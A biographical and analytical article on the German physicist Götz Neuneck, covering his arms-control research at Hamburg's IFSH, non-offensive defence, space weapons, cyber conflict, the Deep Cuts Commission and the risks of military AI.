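# Götz Neuneck: physicist, arms-control researcher and chair of the Pugwash Council

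## How did Neuneck come from physics to arms control?

Götz Neuneck is a German physicist who has worked on arms control throughout his career. He chairs the Council of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, an international organisation of scientists working against nuclear weapons and war, and the Federation of German Scientists (Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler, VDW). According to his Pugwash biography, he held two posts until 2019 at the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH): he was its deputy director and led IFAR², its research group on arms control and disarmament. He has a first degree in physics and a doctorate in mathematics.

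### What physicists do in arms control

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, meant to make war less likely or less destructive, whereas disarmament removes weapons. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired on 5 February 2026, was arms control because it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Such a limit does little good if neither government can check whether the other respects it, so the treaty also provided for data exchanges and inspections. Verification includes all such ways of checking, both legal and technical.

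Arms control needs physicists mostly for technical work, such as checking that countries obey a ban on nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because they could not agree on how to check for underground tests. Explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground, so a government could try to pass off a test as an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction and sends out strong compression waves, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, which puts much more of the energy into shear waves and slow surface waves. Seismologists can tell most explosions from most earthquakes by comparing the sizes of these waves. For confirmation, laboratories search the air for radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear fission produces and that can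 seep out through cracks in the rock. One of the main isotopes, xenon-133, loses half its activity in about five days, so the instruments have to detect tiny traces quickly. These methods made it possible to include a serious system of checks in the 1996 treaty against all nuclear explosions.

In an essay in Neuneck and Schaaf's *Zur Geschichte der Pugwash-Bewegung in Deutschland* (2007), a volume on the German branch of Pugwash, Neuneck counts both test-ban treaties and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences among the agreements to which scientists made important contributions. He also thinks physicists had an unusual opportunity during the Cold War because they had colleagues on the other side, understood the weapons and could see where military technology was heading. As a physicist and Pugwash organiser, he is hardly a disinterested judge of how much influence they had, but the test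 ban supports his narrower technical point.

### Düsseldorf and Starnberg

Neuneck began studying physics and philosophy at the University of Düsseldorf in 1976 and left with a diploma in physics, according to the 2009 *Curriculum Vitae Götz Neuneck* from ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament and conflict research. He finished his studies while the Soviet Union and the United States were deploying new medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe, amid large protests. In 1983, 23 scientists and doctors adopted the Mainz Appeal, which warned of the consequences of a nuclear war in Europe and of new weapon technologies speeding up the arms race. Neuneck's published biographies give no reason for his turn to arms control. In 1984 he joined a research group in Starnberg, near Munich, where a physicist who had also studied philosophy would not have been unusual.

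One of its two leading figures, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, had built his career on the same combination. He worked on the German uranium project during the Second World War. In 1957 he and Werner Heisenberg initiated the Göttingen Declaration, in which eighteen scientists called on West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons and refused to help make, test or use them. That year he also took a chair of philosophy at Hamburg. Neuneck's essay in Neuneck and Schaaf recounts Weizsäcker's view that scientists should examine the effects of their inventions on human life as carefully as they conduct their experiments. The VDW, which he had helped to found, put some of this into practice at a research centre in Hamburg. In 1970 the centre produced a study that used systems analysis to work out what a nuclear war would do to Germany. It also supplied the ideas and many of the people for a new Max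 Planck institute in Starnberg, devoted to the conditions of life in a scientific and technical world.

Von Weizsäcker directed that institute from 1970 to 1980, according to the ZNF, the University of Hamburg's centre for science and peace research. Neuneck therefore came too late for the institute itself and joined the working group of von Weizsäcker and Horst Afheldt, which continued under the Max Planck Society. He stayed until 1987. ISODARCO lists only non-offensive defence as his subject for those years.

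### An army that cannot invade

Non-offensive defence means designing armed forces that can repel an attack but cannot invade. Afheldt did more than anyone else to invent it, and he had West Germany in mind. NATO had fewer conventional forces in Europe than the Warsaw Pact and had relied on nuclear weapons since the late 1950s to make up the difference. If deterrence failed, West Germany would be the battlefield, and its allies might have to use nuclear weapons on or near it. Afheldt wanted a defence that did not depend on using nuclear weapons early.

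His proposal, which he published in 1976 and developed further in the 1980s, replaced the massed tank formations with very small units of light infantry with anti-tank weapons, spread evenly across the whole country. An invading column would have no front line to break through. It could drive in, but it would lose vehicles to one hidden team after another over hundreds of kilometres until the attack wore out. Nuclear weapons would have a secondary role.

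Two features were supposed to take away the incentive to strike first. The first was that such an army would threaten nobody. A government facing tank divisions and long-range bombers may fear in a crisis that it will lose the war if it waits, but anti-tank teams across the border give it no such reason to hurry. The second was that the army would offer few good targets. Suppose one side keeps 100 combat aircraft on five airfields. Five well-aimed nuclear missiles could destroy them all before take-off, so both sides have reason to fire early, one to catch the aircraft on the ground and the other to use them before they are lost. If the defence instead consists of 1,000 soldiers in 100 hidden teams, the attacker would need 100 missiles and would have to know where every team was.

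The wider aim was conventional stability, a balance of non-nuclear forces in which neither side gains by attacking first. It can be written as a pair of conditions. Let D stand for a side's strength in defending its own territory and O for its strength in attacking the other's. Then the balance between A and B is stable if

D(A) > O(B) and D(B) > O(A).

If, to use invented numbers, both sides have a D of 90 and an O of 60, an attack fails whoever starts it. If both have a D of 60 and an O of 90, they are still equal, but whichever side attacks first wins. Because equal numbers don't guarantee stability, many advocates of non-offensive defence distrusted arms talks that aimed only at parity. They preferred to restructure the forces, which one side could begin alone by adding anti-tank teams that raise D but add very little to O.

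Soldiers and strategists raised the serious objection that an army that cannot attack also cannot hit the aggressor's rear. With no air strikes to fear, the aggressor could bring up reinforcements unhindered, and his own territory would be safe while the fighting devastated the defender's. Critics aimed this objection at a plan by Andreas von Bülow, the defence spokesman of the Social Democrats, but it also applies to Afheldt's scheme. Mahncke, Borkenhagen and colleagues (1986) reviewed the competing proposals in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*. In the article on this question, Dieter Mahncke, a political scientist who then worked in the office of the West German president, added that an aggressor may find the risk acceptable if the worst that can happen to him is losing a limited war on somebody else's soil.

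The advocates replied that NATO's existing doctrine would not have spared West German soil either. Mahncke himself said that NATO planned only for a war that began with Warsaw Pact troops crossing the border, and under that doctrine nuclear escalation might follow. Thinly spread forces would at least make a nuclear war less likely, so the damage should be smaller whatever happened to the territory. Mahncke agreed that thinning out the forces would reduce the temptation to use nuclear weapons against them, but not if a plan kept massed armour further back, as several did. The critics' position also has a problem, because aircraft that can reach the enemy's rear are the ones he will want to destroy at the start of a war, and buying them renews the pressure on both sides to strike first. Mahncke saw clear advantages in the opposite strategy, an immediate counterattack into Czechoslovakia and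 East Germany, but conceded that Moscow might respond by stationing more troops in Eastern Europe.

The sanctuary objection is strong if one expects a government to invade deliberately, but Afheldt has the better argument if the danger is a war that neither side wants and that starts because both are afraid to wait.

Dispersal also raised a mathematical worry. Under Lanchester's square law, a standard simple model of combat from the First World War, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. Between equally effective forces, the difference of the squares of their numbers therefore stays constant during a fight. Two forces of 100 destroy each other. But if one of them splits into two halves of 50 that fight one after the other, the concentrated side has √(100² − 50²), or about 87, soldiers left after the first battle and about 71 after the second.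 Against ten groups of ten, it would keep about 95. On these figures, Afheldt's network looks vulnerable to being defeated one group at a time. The usual answer is that the relevant number in the law is how many guns can fire at the same target, and modern weapons allow scattered teams to concentrate their fire without gathering in one place. Prepared positions also help the defender. By an old rule of thumb, a defender can hold against a breakthrough with a third of the attacker's strength, though the rule covers only single engagements and fails when the attacker surprises the defender.

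Later designers were less strict than Afheldt. The West German study group on alternative security policy (SAS) combined a fixed "web" of infantry with mobile armoured "spiders". The spiders could counterattack inside the web but depended on it so heavily that they could do little outside it.

It is hard to say how much of this reached policy. In his *Obituary of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker* (Physics Today, 2007), written for the German Pugwash group, Neuneck states that the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe included elements of the Starnberg work. The treaty does resemble that work. Its negotiators set out to reduce the capacity for surprise attack and large-scale offensives, and it cut tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Soviet leadership had also taken up the idea of a defensive military posture in 1986 and 1987. But a tribute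 by a former member of the Starnberg group is weak evidence of influence, and governments had their own reasons to worry about surprise attacks.

### Maryland and the Hamburg doctorate

In 1988 Neuneck moved to the IFSH on a two-year scholarship from the Volkswagen Foundation and joined CENSIS, a working group that studied how new weapon technologies affect stability. During the scholarship he also did research at the University of Maryland's School of Public Affairs, where ISODARCO names two professors, the political scientist Catherine Kelleher and the physicist Steve Fetter, so he was again working between the two fields. In March 1989, after almost two years of talks about the mandate alone, NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened the negotiations that led to the treaty on conventional forces, and a specialism that had belonged to peace researchers was suddenly useful to governments. Neuneck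 joined the research staff of the IFSH that year.

Neuneck earned his doctorate in mathematics (Dr. rer. nat., the German doctorate in the natural sciences) at the University of Hamburg. In 1995 he published *Die Modellierung konventioneller Stabilität und Abrüstung* ("The modelling of conventional stability and disarmament") in Baden-Baden. This is very probably his thesis, since the subject fits a mathematics doctorate by someone with his background and the year matches his CV, although he does not call it one when he cites it in Neuneck and Schaaf. He cites it there for a passage on how meetings between American, Soviet and other scientists influenced the steps towards disarmament at the end of the Cold War, so the book may deal with the politics of the period as well as with models.

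Sources disagree on the date of the doctorate. ISODARCO gives 1995, while the IFSH's own biography, *Prof. Dr. Götz Neuneck*, gives 1985 and adds that after receiving the doctorate he became a researcher under Egon Bahr, the former West German minister who then directed the institute. The later date fits the rest of the record, including the 1995 book, much better. In 1985 Neuneck was in Starnberg, at the other end of the country from the institute, and by the IFSH's own dates he had finished his physics degree only a year earlier, which leaves almost no time for a doctorate in another subject.

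A one-digit error would explain the year but not the order of events. IFSH's *Professor Dr. Götz Neuneck retires* credits him with 30 years at the institute. Counting back from 2019 puts his start in 1989, six years before his doctorate if 1995 is right. Perhaps whoever wrote the biography inferred the order from the wrong date.

The sources also differ on when he finished at Düsseldorf. The CV gives 1983 and the IFSH biography gives 1984. Either year fits a 1984 start in Starnberg, and nothing else in the record shows which is correct.

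## What did Neuneck do at the Hamburg institute?

The city of Hamburg created the IFSH in 1971 to research peace and security and to advise politicians on both. Its first director, Wolf Graf von Baudissin, was a retired general, and the German armed forces have regularly sent the institute a staff officer since his time. Egon Bahr, who had negotiated West Germany's treaties with Moscow and East Berlin in the early 1970s, ran the institute from 1984 to 1994. According to the institute's own report for an outside evaluation, *Sachbericht zur Evaluierung* (2015), it became known in those years for its work on common security, the idea that neither side in a nuclear standoff can make itself safe by threatening the other. Afheldt's army without tank divisions was one way to put this idea into practice, so Neuneck did not have to change the focus of his work much.

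### From researcher to acting director

According to ISODARCO, Neuneck was a researcher from 1989 and worked on new military technologies, missile defence, weapons in space and the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Until 2003 he also belonged to CENSIS, the working group on weapon technologies and stability. The group probably extended beyond the institute, since an article for the American Physical Society links to CENSIS pages at the University of Hamburg's informatics department.

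Modernisation can upset a military balance even if neither side adds a weapon. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and a missile has a 50% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. A country that fires all 100 leaves its opponent with about 50. If better guidance raises the chance to 90%, only about ten survive, and both sides have much more reason to fire first.

In 2003 Neuneck became head of the institute's arms-control group, IFAR². According to the European Leadership Network, an association of security experts and former officials, he is also a professor in the university's faculty of mathematics, informatics and natural sciences. His CV from about 2009 includes the title, but his biographies do not give the date he received it.

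From 2008 to 2018 he was scientific director of the master's programme in peace and security studies. The institute and the university launched this one-year course in 2002 as the first master's degree in peace research in Germany. His CV lists him as teaching on it from 2001, which looks like a year too early. According to IFSH's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2017*, the sixteenth intake started in October 2017, so the first would have started in 2002.

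Neuneck probably became deputy director between 2009 and 2013, and he held the post until he retired. The CV does not mention the post, but Pugwash's *Götz Neuneck*, a profile from November 2013, does.

When the director, Michael Brzoska, left on 30 September 2016, Neuneck became acting head jointly with Wolfgang Zellner, who led the institute's research on the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They ran the institute until Ursula Schröder took over on 1 October 2017. It had shrunk before they took over. IFSH's *Jahresbericht 2016* lists just under 13 full-time research posts, down from 18 in 2012, and €680,000 in outside funding, down from about €1 million in 2013. Outside evaluators had praised the institute's advisory work that year but wanted more peer-reviewed articles and more competitive research grants. Hamburg responded with extra money, mainly for 2018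 and 2019, and outside funding rose above €1.5 million in 2017. The two grants that the institute singled out went to projects led by colleagues, so the acting directors can be credited with a steady year and only part of the recovery.

Neuneck retired in mid-October 2019, after a symposium at which he lectured on the natural sciences and peace research. He has stayed on as a senior research fellow, and IFSH lists a policy brief from June 2026 among his publications.

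### The arms-control group

The institute founded IFAR² in 2001 to combine physics with social science. Its members worked out what new weapons could do, how they might affect relations between states and what limits governments could agree on.

IFSH's *Jahresbericht 2004* calls the group the interdisciplinary research group on disarmament, arms control and new technologies, or IFAR. The institute later replaced "new technologies" with "risk technologies" (*Risikotechnologien*), and the extra R presumably explains the small 2 in IFAR². Among English-language biographies, Pugwash's uses the older name and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Göetz Neuneck* uses the newer one.

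Until 2013 much of the group's work was on missile defence, weapons in space and tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, the shorter-range arms that no treaty limited. It later studied drones and cyberwarfare. The group depended heavily on project money. From 2010 to 2013 the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for a project on reducing the importance of tactical nuclear weapons, which the group ran with partners in Britain and the United States. They held 13 round tables and workshops in NATO countries. The group also worked for the German Foreign Office and the federal civil-protection agency, and it contributed heavily to a 2013 survey of cyber security for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

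The team was small for the number of subjects it covered. In its 2015 report, the IFSH said the group needed at least one permanent scientist and a junior scientist in support, which the budget could not cover. The money came in 2019, as Neuneck was leaving, when the Foreign Office began funding a four-year project on arms control and new technologies with four million euros, according to IFSH's *Jahresbericht 2019*. Ulrich Kühn, who had joined as deputy head in November 2018, was to take over the group.

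### Judging a weapon before anyone deploys it

Preventive arms control means assessing a military technology before deployment and limiting it if it looks dangerous. It is easier to give up a weapon before an army has bought it, trained with it and built plans around it. In 1995, for example, states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had made them a standard weapon. Neuneck and his colleague Reinhard Mutz edited a book on the method in 2000, which Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler cite in their article on the subject. Outside the Hamburg group, Petermann, Socher and Wennrich also studied the method in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, for the office that advises the Bundestag, the German parliament, on technology.

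*Militär-Technikfolgenabschätzung und präventive Rüstungskontrolle* explains that the work starts with a technical forecast, in which scientists estimate what a weapon could do, who could build it and how soon. They then assess it against a set of criteria. German researchers usually ask whether it would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, make a first strike more tempting, start an arms race, or endanger people and the environment. If the weapon fails this assessment, they look for a suitable limit, such as a ban on testing, deployment or use, or a cap on numbers. Finally they design the verification, and may then have to revise the limit, because a narrow ban that others can check may be worth more than a broad, unverifiable one. No authority above states can impose these limits, so they have to be ones that governments will accept voluntarily.

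The group applied its method to space weapons. Neuneck and Rothkirch wrote *Weltraumbewaffnung und Optionen für präventive Rüstungskontrolle* (2006) for the German Foundation for Peace Research. Their definition of a space weapon covered any object in space, or acting into space, that damages or destroys satellites, including a missile fired from the ground. At the time, no state had such weapons ready for use in orbit. Russia had an outdated ground-based system, the United States was debating its next steps, and there were rumours about China.

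They gave three reasons against space weapons. The first was cost. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and is near any given place for only a few minutes. If one weapon is within range of a place for a twentieth of the time, its owner needs at least twenty to keep one there constantly. The second reason was that tests leave debris in orbits that everyone uses. Fragments can hit satellites at 10 kilometres per second, when a one-kilogram piece carries 50 million joules, about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. The third was that the United States had the most to lose if others followed its example.

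American advocates of space weapons also pointed to the dependence on satellites but drew the opposite conclusion. In 2001, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor" and wanted the means to defend the satellites. The dispute is therefore largely about whether weapons in orbit can protect anything at a reasonable price, and Neuneck and Rothkirch have the stronger argument on cost.

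As a remedy, they proposed a binding, verifiable ban on all space weapons. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons. As steps toward a full ban, states could take confidence-building measures, track objects in orbit better and set up a UN space agency.

Their forecast held up better than their proposed remedy. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 trackable fragments. India and Russia later carried out similar tests. There is still no general ban, but in 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of missiles against satellites, and the UN General Assembly called on other states to do the same. Stopping these tests is a much smaller step than a general ban, but it is easy to verify because radars around the world can detect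 the debris.

An obvious objection to this method is that many technologies are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. A rocket that launches satellites has much in common with a missile, and a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also ram it. Critics can therefore argue that nobody can judge such a technology in advance, and that any limit will either block useful work or fail to cover the weapons.

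The space study suggests a partial answer, which is to limit what states do with a technology rather than the technology itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this by banning chlorine as a weapon but not for treating water. The approach works well for anti-satellite missiles, because launching a satellite looks quite different from blowing one up. It works much less well for the repair craft, where the difference may lie only in the operator's intentions. The wording of the definition also matters, because the German summary covers objects that damage or destroy satellites, while the English one covers objects capable of doing so, which would include almost any satellite that can manoeuvre. For these cases, advance notice of close approaches is probably more realistic than a ban.

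### Advising governments and parliament

In May 2005 Neuneck was a member of the German delegation to the New York review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The conference ended without agreement on any substantive measures. His CV lists him as a participant but doesn't describe what he contributed.

Neuneck's work at the institute included research for the Bundestag. In 2001 a parliamentary committee asked the Bundestag's technology office to monitor military technology continuously, according to *Die militärische Nutzung des Weltraums und Möglichkeiten der Rüstungskontrolle* (Petermann, Coenen and Grünwald, 2004). The office later commissioned the Hamburg group to assess the military use of unmanned systems. In 2018 Neuneck and three colleagues wrote another study for the office, of more than 100 pages, according to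 IFSH's *Jahresbericht 2018*. That November he, Zellner and Kühn also attended a disarmament meeting with the foreign minister, Heiko Maas.

The Foreign Office also sent him to the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the US State Department had set up to work out how states could check that others were giving up nuclear weapons. Neuneck joined its working group on verifying declarations of nuclear weapons. In 2018 he attended its meetings in Stockholm, Seoul and London and wrote several working papers. South Korean diplomats consulted him that year on how to verify the removal of nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula.

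Inspectors in such a scheme have to confirm that a container holds a warhead without learning how the warhead works. They may also be unable to open every container. Suppose a state presents 100 containers but has put dummies in ten of them to keep ten warheads. If inspectors test 20 at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. But sampling can't reveal warheads hidden somewhere else, so checking a declaration is harder than counting the items in it.

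### The Deep Cuts Commission

Neuneck's most prominent policy project, the Deep Cuts Commission, began in 2013. It brought together 21 experts and former officials, seven each from the United States, Russia and Germany, for unofficial talks, known as Track II talks. It first met in Hamburg that October. The Deep Cuts Commission (2014) lists the IFSH, the Arms Control Association in Washington and IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, as organisers of that meeting, and the German Foreign Office among the funders.

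Neuneck led the project and was a member of the commission, but he did not create it alone. The IFSH credits several of its disarmament experts with the initiative, while the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg* lists another of the institute's researchers as the founder. The commission as a whole made the recommendations.

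The Deep Cuts Commission's first report, *Preparing for Deep Cuts*, was about going below the limits of New START. Neuneck helped to present it in Washington in April 2014. The report points out that the United States and Russia still had over 90% of the world's nuclear weapons and had not begun talks on further reductions. It urged dialogue and changes in nuclear doctrine. Russia had annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the commission's aims soon became more modest. Its third report, *Back from the Brink* (2016), gave priority to stopping military incidents from escalating. The 15 key recommendations relied largely on existing arms-control and confidence-building measures, with special attention to the Baltic area.

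The commission also discussed the INF treaty, the 1987 ban on American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile. According to Russia Matters, the commission wanted a special body to deal with the technical questions, along with tighter export controls on missile technology and restraint in nuclear modernisation. The proposal for a special body was sensible because the dispute centred on a technical question, the missile's range, but the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

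It is hard to tell how much governments listened. In August 2017 the German foreign minister, Sigmar Gabriel, met members of the commission for 90 minutes. In its 2018 report, the IFSH says in one place that the commission's results went directly into political consultations between the United States and Russia, but elsewhere calls these Track II (unofficial) consultations, which is more modest and more plausible. The INF treaty and New START are both gone, and the commission has little to show in treaties. Unofficial talks can still be useful, though, if they keep experts in contact while their governments are barely speaking.

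Even that contact has probably become harder. The current project page, IFSH's *Challenges to Deep Cuts*, lists only the Arms Control Association as a partner and no longer mentions IMEMO. The likely reason is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which German research organisations froze cooperation with Russian state institutions.

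## What has Neuneck published, and what does he argue?

Neuneck has written mostly reports, book chapters and policy papers, many of them with colleagues. He writes about different weapons, but his main questions go back to Starnberg: does a new weapon give either side a reason to strike first, and could anyone verify compliance with a limit on it?

### High-tech armies and their opponents

In 1991 American forces used precision bombs and satellite navigation to help defeat Iraq's army in six weeks. Many strategists concluded that computers and sensors were changing war fundamentally, and called this a revolution in military affairs. Neuneck wrote about computer simulation and modern warfare in 1994. He wrote about the revolution in military affairs in 2008, in an article for the journal *Complexity* and in a working paper with Christian Alwardt.

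In *The Revolution in Military Affairs, its Driving Forces, Elements and Complexity* (2008), Neuneck and Alwardt accepted that America's smaller, more powerful forces won battles. But they doubted that these victories had made the world more stable, because weaker opponents adapted. Some sought weapons of mass destruction, while others turned to cheap methods such as bombs set off by mobile phone. Precision weapons kept down casualties among the troops who used them, but not necessarily on the other side.

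The 2003 Iraq war supports the paper's main point, that winning battles quickly does not settle a war. Baghdad fell within three weeks, and a defender of the revolution could fairly say that the technology worked and the trouble came from the occupation. The link to weapons of mass destruction is harder to prove. North Korea, for example, began its nuclear programme well before 1991.

Neuneck and Alwardt called for new methods of arms control and for talks between armed forces and civil society before a war begins. Neuneck (2025) still separated tactical from strategic success in slides for a lecture in Wuppertal, where he judged that the air and missile war against infrastructure in Ukraine had brought only tactical advantages.

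### Cyber conflict

*The Cyber Index* (2013) is a survey that the Hamburg group helped to produce for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Its two main authors were Neuneck and James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Lewis counted national cyber programmes and found that 114 of the 193 UN members had one in August 2012, up from 68 a year earlier, and that 47 gave their armed forces a role. Neuneck wrote about international organisations and confidence-building measures, which are steps such as sharing information or giving notice of exercises that lower the risk of misreading an opponent. He asked whether the measures used in the Cold War would work in computer networks.

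Neuneck thought ordinary arms control mostly would not work for cyberweapons. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, and most of the technology has civilian uses. Investigators often cannot prove who launched an attack, let alone that a government ordered it. A satellite can count missile silos, but an attack program fits on a memory stick, and anyone who has it can copy it in seconds. Neuneck concluded that a ban on developing cyberweapons was infeasible because it would be nearly impossible to verify. He also saw a big obstacle to a promise not to use them first. Lewis had argued that such a promise would mean giving up espionage, since spies and attackers use similar techniques, and many states already spy this way.

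He proposed more modest steps. States could list facilities that nobody may attack, such as hospitals and water supplies. They could announce cyber exercises, compare doctrines in seminars and set up direct links for reporting incidents. Suppose a power company finds foreign intruders in its network on the day a neighbouring army begins a large exercise. A government that knew about the exercise and had someone to call could try to find out whether the two were connected before responding.

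Confidence-building is meant for conflicts that neither side wants, and it doesn't stop a government that has decided to attack. In 2015 a UN expert group that included Russia agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. In December of that year, Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers. Still, Neuneck judged well what governments would accept. OSCE members adopted their first set of confidence-building measures for cyberspace in December 2013, seven months after the survey appeared.

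### Missile defence and satellites

*AI, Space, Nuclear Risks and Arms Control* (Hegewisch, 2026) collects four papers from a Sino-German conference held in November 2025 by the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the Social Democrats. Neuneck's chapter is about space weapons and missile defence, which he treats as largely the same problem.

A satellite is an easier target than a warhead because it is fragile and repeats an orbit that radar can measure beforehand, while nobody knows a warhead's path in advance. A system that can stop warheads in space can therefore usually destroy satellites in low orbits too. The US Navy demonstrated this in 2008, when it shot down a failing spy satellite with an SM-3, the type of interceptor that NATO's missile defence in Europe uses.

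Neuneck worries most about early warning. The United States and Russia can launch their nuclear missiles as soon as their sensors indicate an attack, and satellites are the first to detect one. If those satellites failed in a crisis, a government might mistake the failure for the start of a nuclear strike.

He thinks Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would make this worse. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, and Trump announced $25 billion for the system that May. Neuneck calls it overambitious and unfeasible. He also warns that its interceptors could attack the early-warning satellites in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up.

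An interceptor based in low orbit would be fast enough to attack a satellite in geostationary orbit. The climb takes about 2.4 kilometres per second of extra speed, and an interceptor that has to catch a rising missile within minutes generally needs more. But the climb lasts about five hours, so the satellite's owner might well see the attack coming. Owners of satellites in low orbits would have far less warning.

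Neuneck wants states to prohibit interceptors in orbit and agree on a binding ban on anti-satellite tests. He also asks every military with missile defences to declare that it will not use them against satellites. He proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers exchange lists of the early-warning satellites they cannot do without, and that states set up "keep-out" zones around the most important ones. He suggests that Europe and China could begin with joint seminars and visits to space facilities.

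Supporters of Golden Dome would answer that no government should give up a chance to protect its cities in return for promises. Neuneck expects Russia and China to respond with more anti-satellite weapons and with satellites that are harder to detect. If they do, the shield would provide less protection than its price suggests. He is probably right, since a new anti-satellite weapon is likely to cost much less than a shield in orbit.

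His own proposals vary in quality. The declaration is weak, because an interceptor can be used against satellites whatever its owner has promised. An attacker could learn from the lists which satellites matter most, though the main rivals probably know already. Keep-out zones are better, since radars and telescopes can detect an approaching spacecraft. They would work best in geostationary orbit, where satellites hold nearly fixed positions. In low orbits, thousands of satellites cross each other's paths at several kilometres per second, so a zone of any size would be hard to keep clear.

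Neuneck puts only part of the blame on Washington. He accepts the Western criticism that the treaty Russia and China proposed in 2008 defines space weapons poorly, leaves out missiles fired from the ground and would be difficult to verify. But he complains that Western governments have offered hardly any serious solutions to these problems. This is a little harsh on Britain, which, as he notes, led a UN initiative in 2020 on responsible behaviour in space.

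### Autonomous weapons and AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, fits this definition. It searches an area for radar signals, locates the source and dives into it.

Grünwald and Kehl (2020) write in *Autonome Waffensysteme*, a report for the Bundestag's technology office, that armies want such weapons mainly because the weapons need no radio link to a base and do not have to wait for a human to react. They also describe a stricter category, armed machines that can pursue a goal in complex, changing surroundings without any human control, and found none in existence in 2020. The definition matters a great deal for a treaty, because a ban on the broad category would cover the Harpy, while a ban on the strict one would have covered no weapon they found at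 the time.

Neuneck may have contributed to that report. He and three colleagues wrote a study for the technology office, TAB, in 2018, and TAB's summary, *Autonomous weapon systems*, gives the project's dates as 2017 to 2020. But Grünwald and Kehl are the report's authors, so its conclusions are not evidence of Neuneck's views.

The statements on military AI that are clearly Neuneck's own are short. IFSH credits him with leading projects on the future of warfare, with an emphasis on AI, autonomy and networking. In the Wuppertal slides he names AI and quantum technology as examples of technologies that are increasingly becoming political instruments. He describes the Shahed, an Iranian drone that Russia uses against Ukraine, as partly autonomous, able to attack in swarms and resistant to electronic jamming. It flies at only 185 kilometres per hour with a 60-kilogram warhead, so its low price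 and large numbers matter more than its performance.

In the slides, Neuneck also warns that nuclear war could start by accident, for example after an early-warning failure or a miscalculation, but he does not attribute that danger to AI. To counter the nuclear arms race, he proposes a verifiable ban on new nuclear-armed delivery systems. It would cover strategic cruise missiles, combat drones and hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound.

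Tobias Fella and Lucian Bumeder make a much fuller argument about human control in the AI chapter of the 2026 brief. Neuneck did not write that chapter, although the IFSH website lists him as a co-author of the brief as a whole.

Fella and Bumeder distinguish two ways in which AI could contribute to a nuclear war. In accidental escalation, nuclear weapons go off without a decision by the country's leader. Requiring a person to approve the launch, known as keeping a "human in the loop", protects against this. Human approval helps much less with inadvertent escalation, in which a leader decides to use nuclear weapons because of false information or in a conflict that neither side meant to take so far.

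A conventional war could move closer to nuclear war even if humans approved every step. Software turns satellite images, radar data and intercepted phone signals into a list of targets. An officer has a minute to approve a strike on a missile launcher and does not learn that it can also carry nuclear missiles. After the strike, the other side suspects an attack on its nuclear forces and moves its remaining launchers out of their bases. The first side sees them leaving and assumes the other side is preparing to fire.

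The two authors want targeting software to flag targets that may have a nuclear role. They also want states to keep using two independent physical signs of a missile attack, heat and radar, and to have teams test their systems by trying to make them fail.

The two-sensor rule connects their chapter with Neuneck's, because satellites detect the heat. Suppose the satellites and the radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently. Both will raise one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If an attack knocks out the satellites, the radars alone will raise a false alarm about every three years. AI could similarly weaken this safeguard without any attack if one program interprets both signals and a single error affects both.

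Neuneck has also worked on military AI as an organiser. In November 2025 the VDW and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats, held a conference in Berlin on peace and security in the age of AI. Neuneck led the project behind it, which received €2,800, according to Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Knowledge Transfer on Peace and Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the unsigned project description, public debate neglects what AI means for peace. The description expresses hope that politicians will listen more closely to scientists, but recommends no particular limits on weapons.

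VDW's *Newsletter 02 2025* (2025) announced another event that year, at which Neuneck was to speak on the nuclear threat and K. H. Bläsius on AI and nuclear weapons. Neuneck's own expertise is still mainly in missiles, satellites and warheads.

### Would limits on autonomous weapons work?

A remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical because the difference is in their software, which the owner could change the day after an inspection. Neuneck found the same problem with cyberweapons, so he rejected a ban on developing them.

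His proposed ban on nuclear-armed drones avoids the difficulty because inspectors would look for a warhead and would not need to examine the code. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could already use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. But the ban would affect very few weapons, since drones such as those used in Ukraine carry conventional explosives.

For conventional weapons, many campaigners and some governments would rather regulate how they are used. They want "meaningful human control", which Grünwald and Kehl break down into three conditions: the operator must have adequate information about the attack's aim, effects and context; a person must start the attack by a deliberate act; and those responsible must be answerable for the consequences. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgement", arguing that autonomous functions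 are sometimes faster and more precise than a person.

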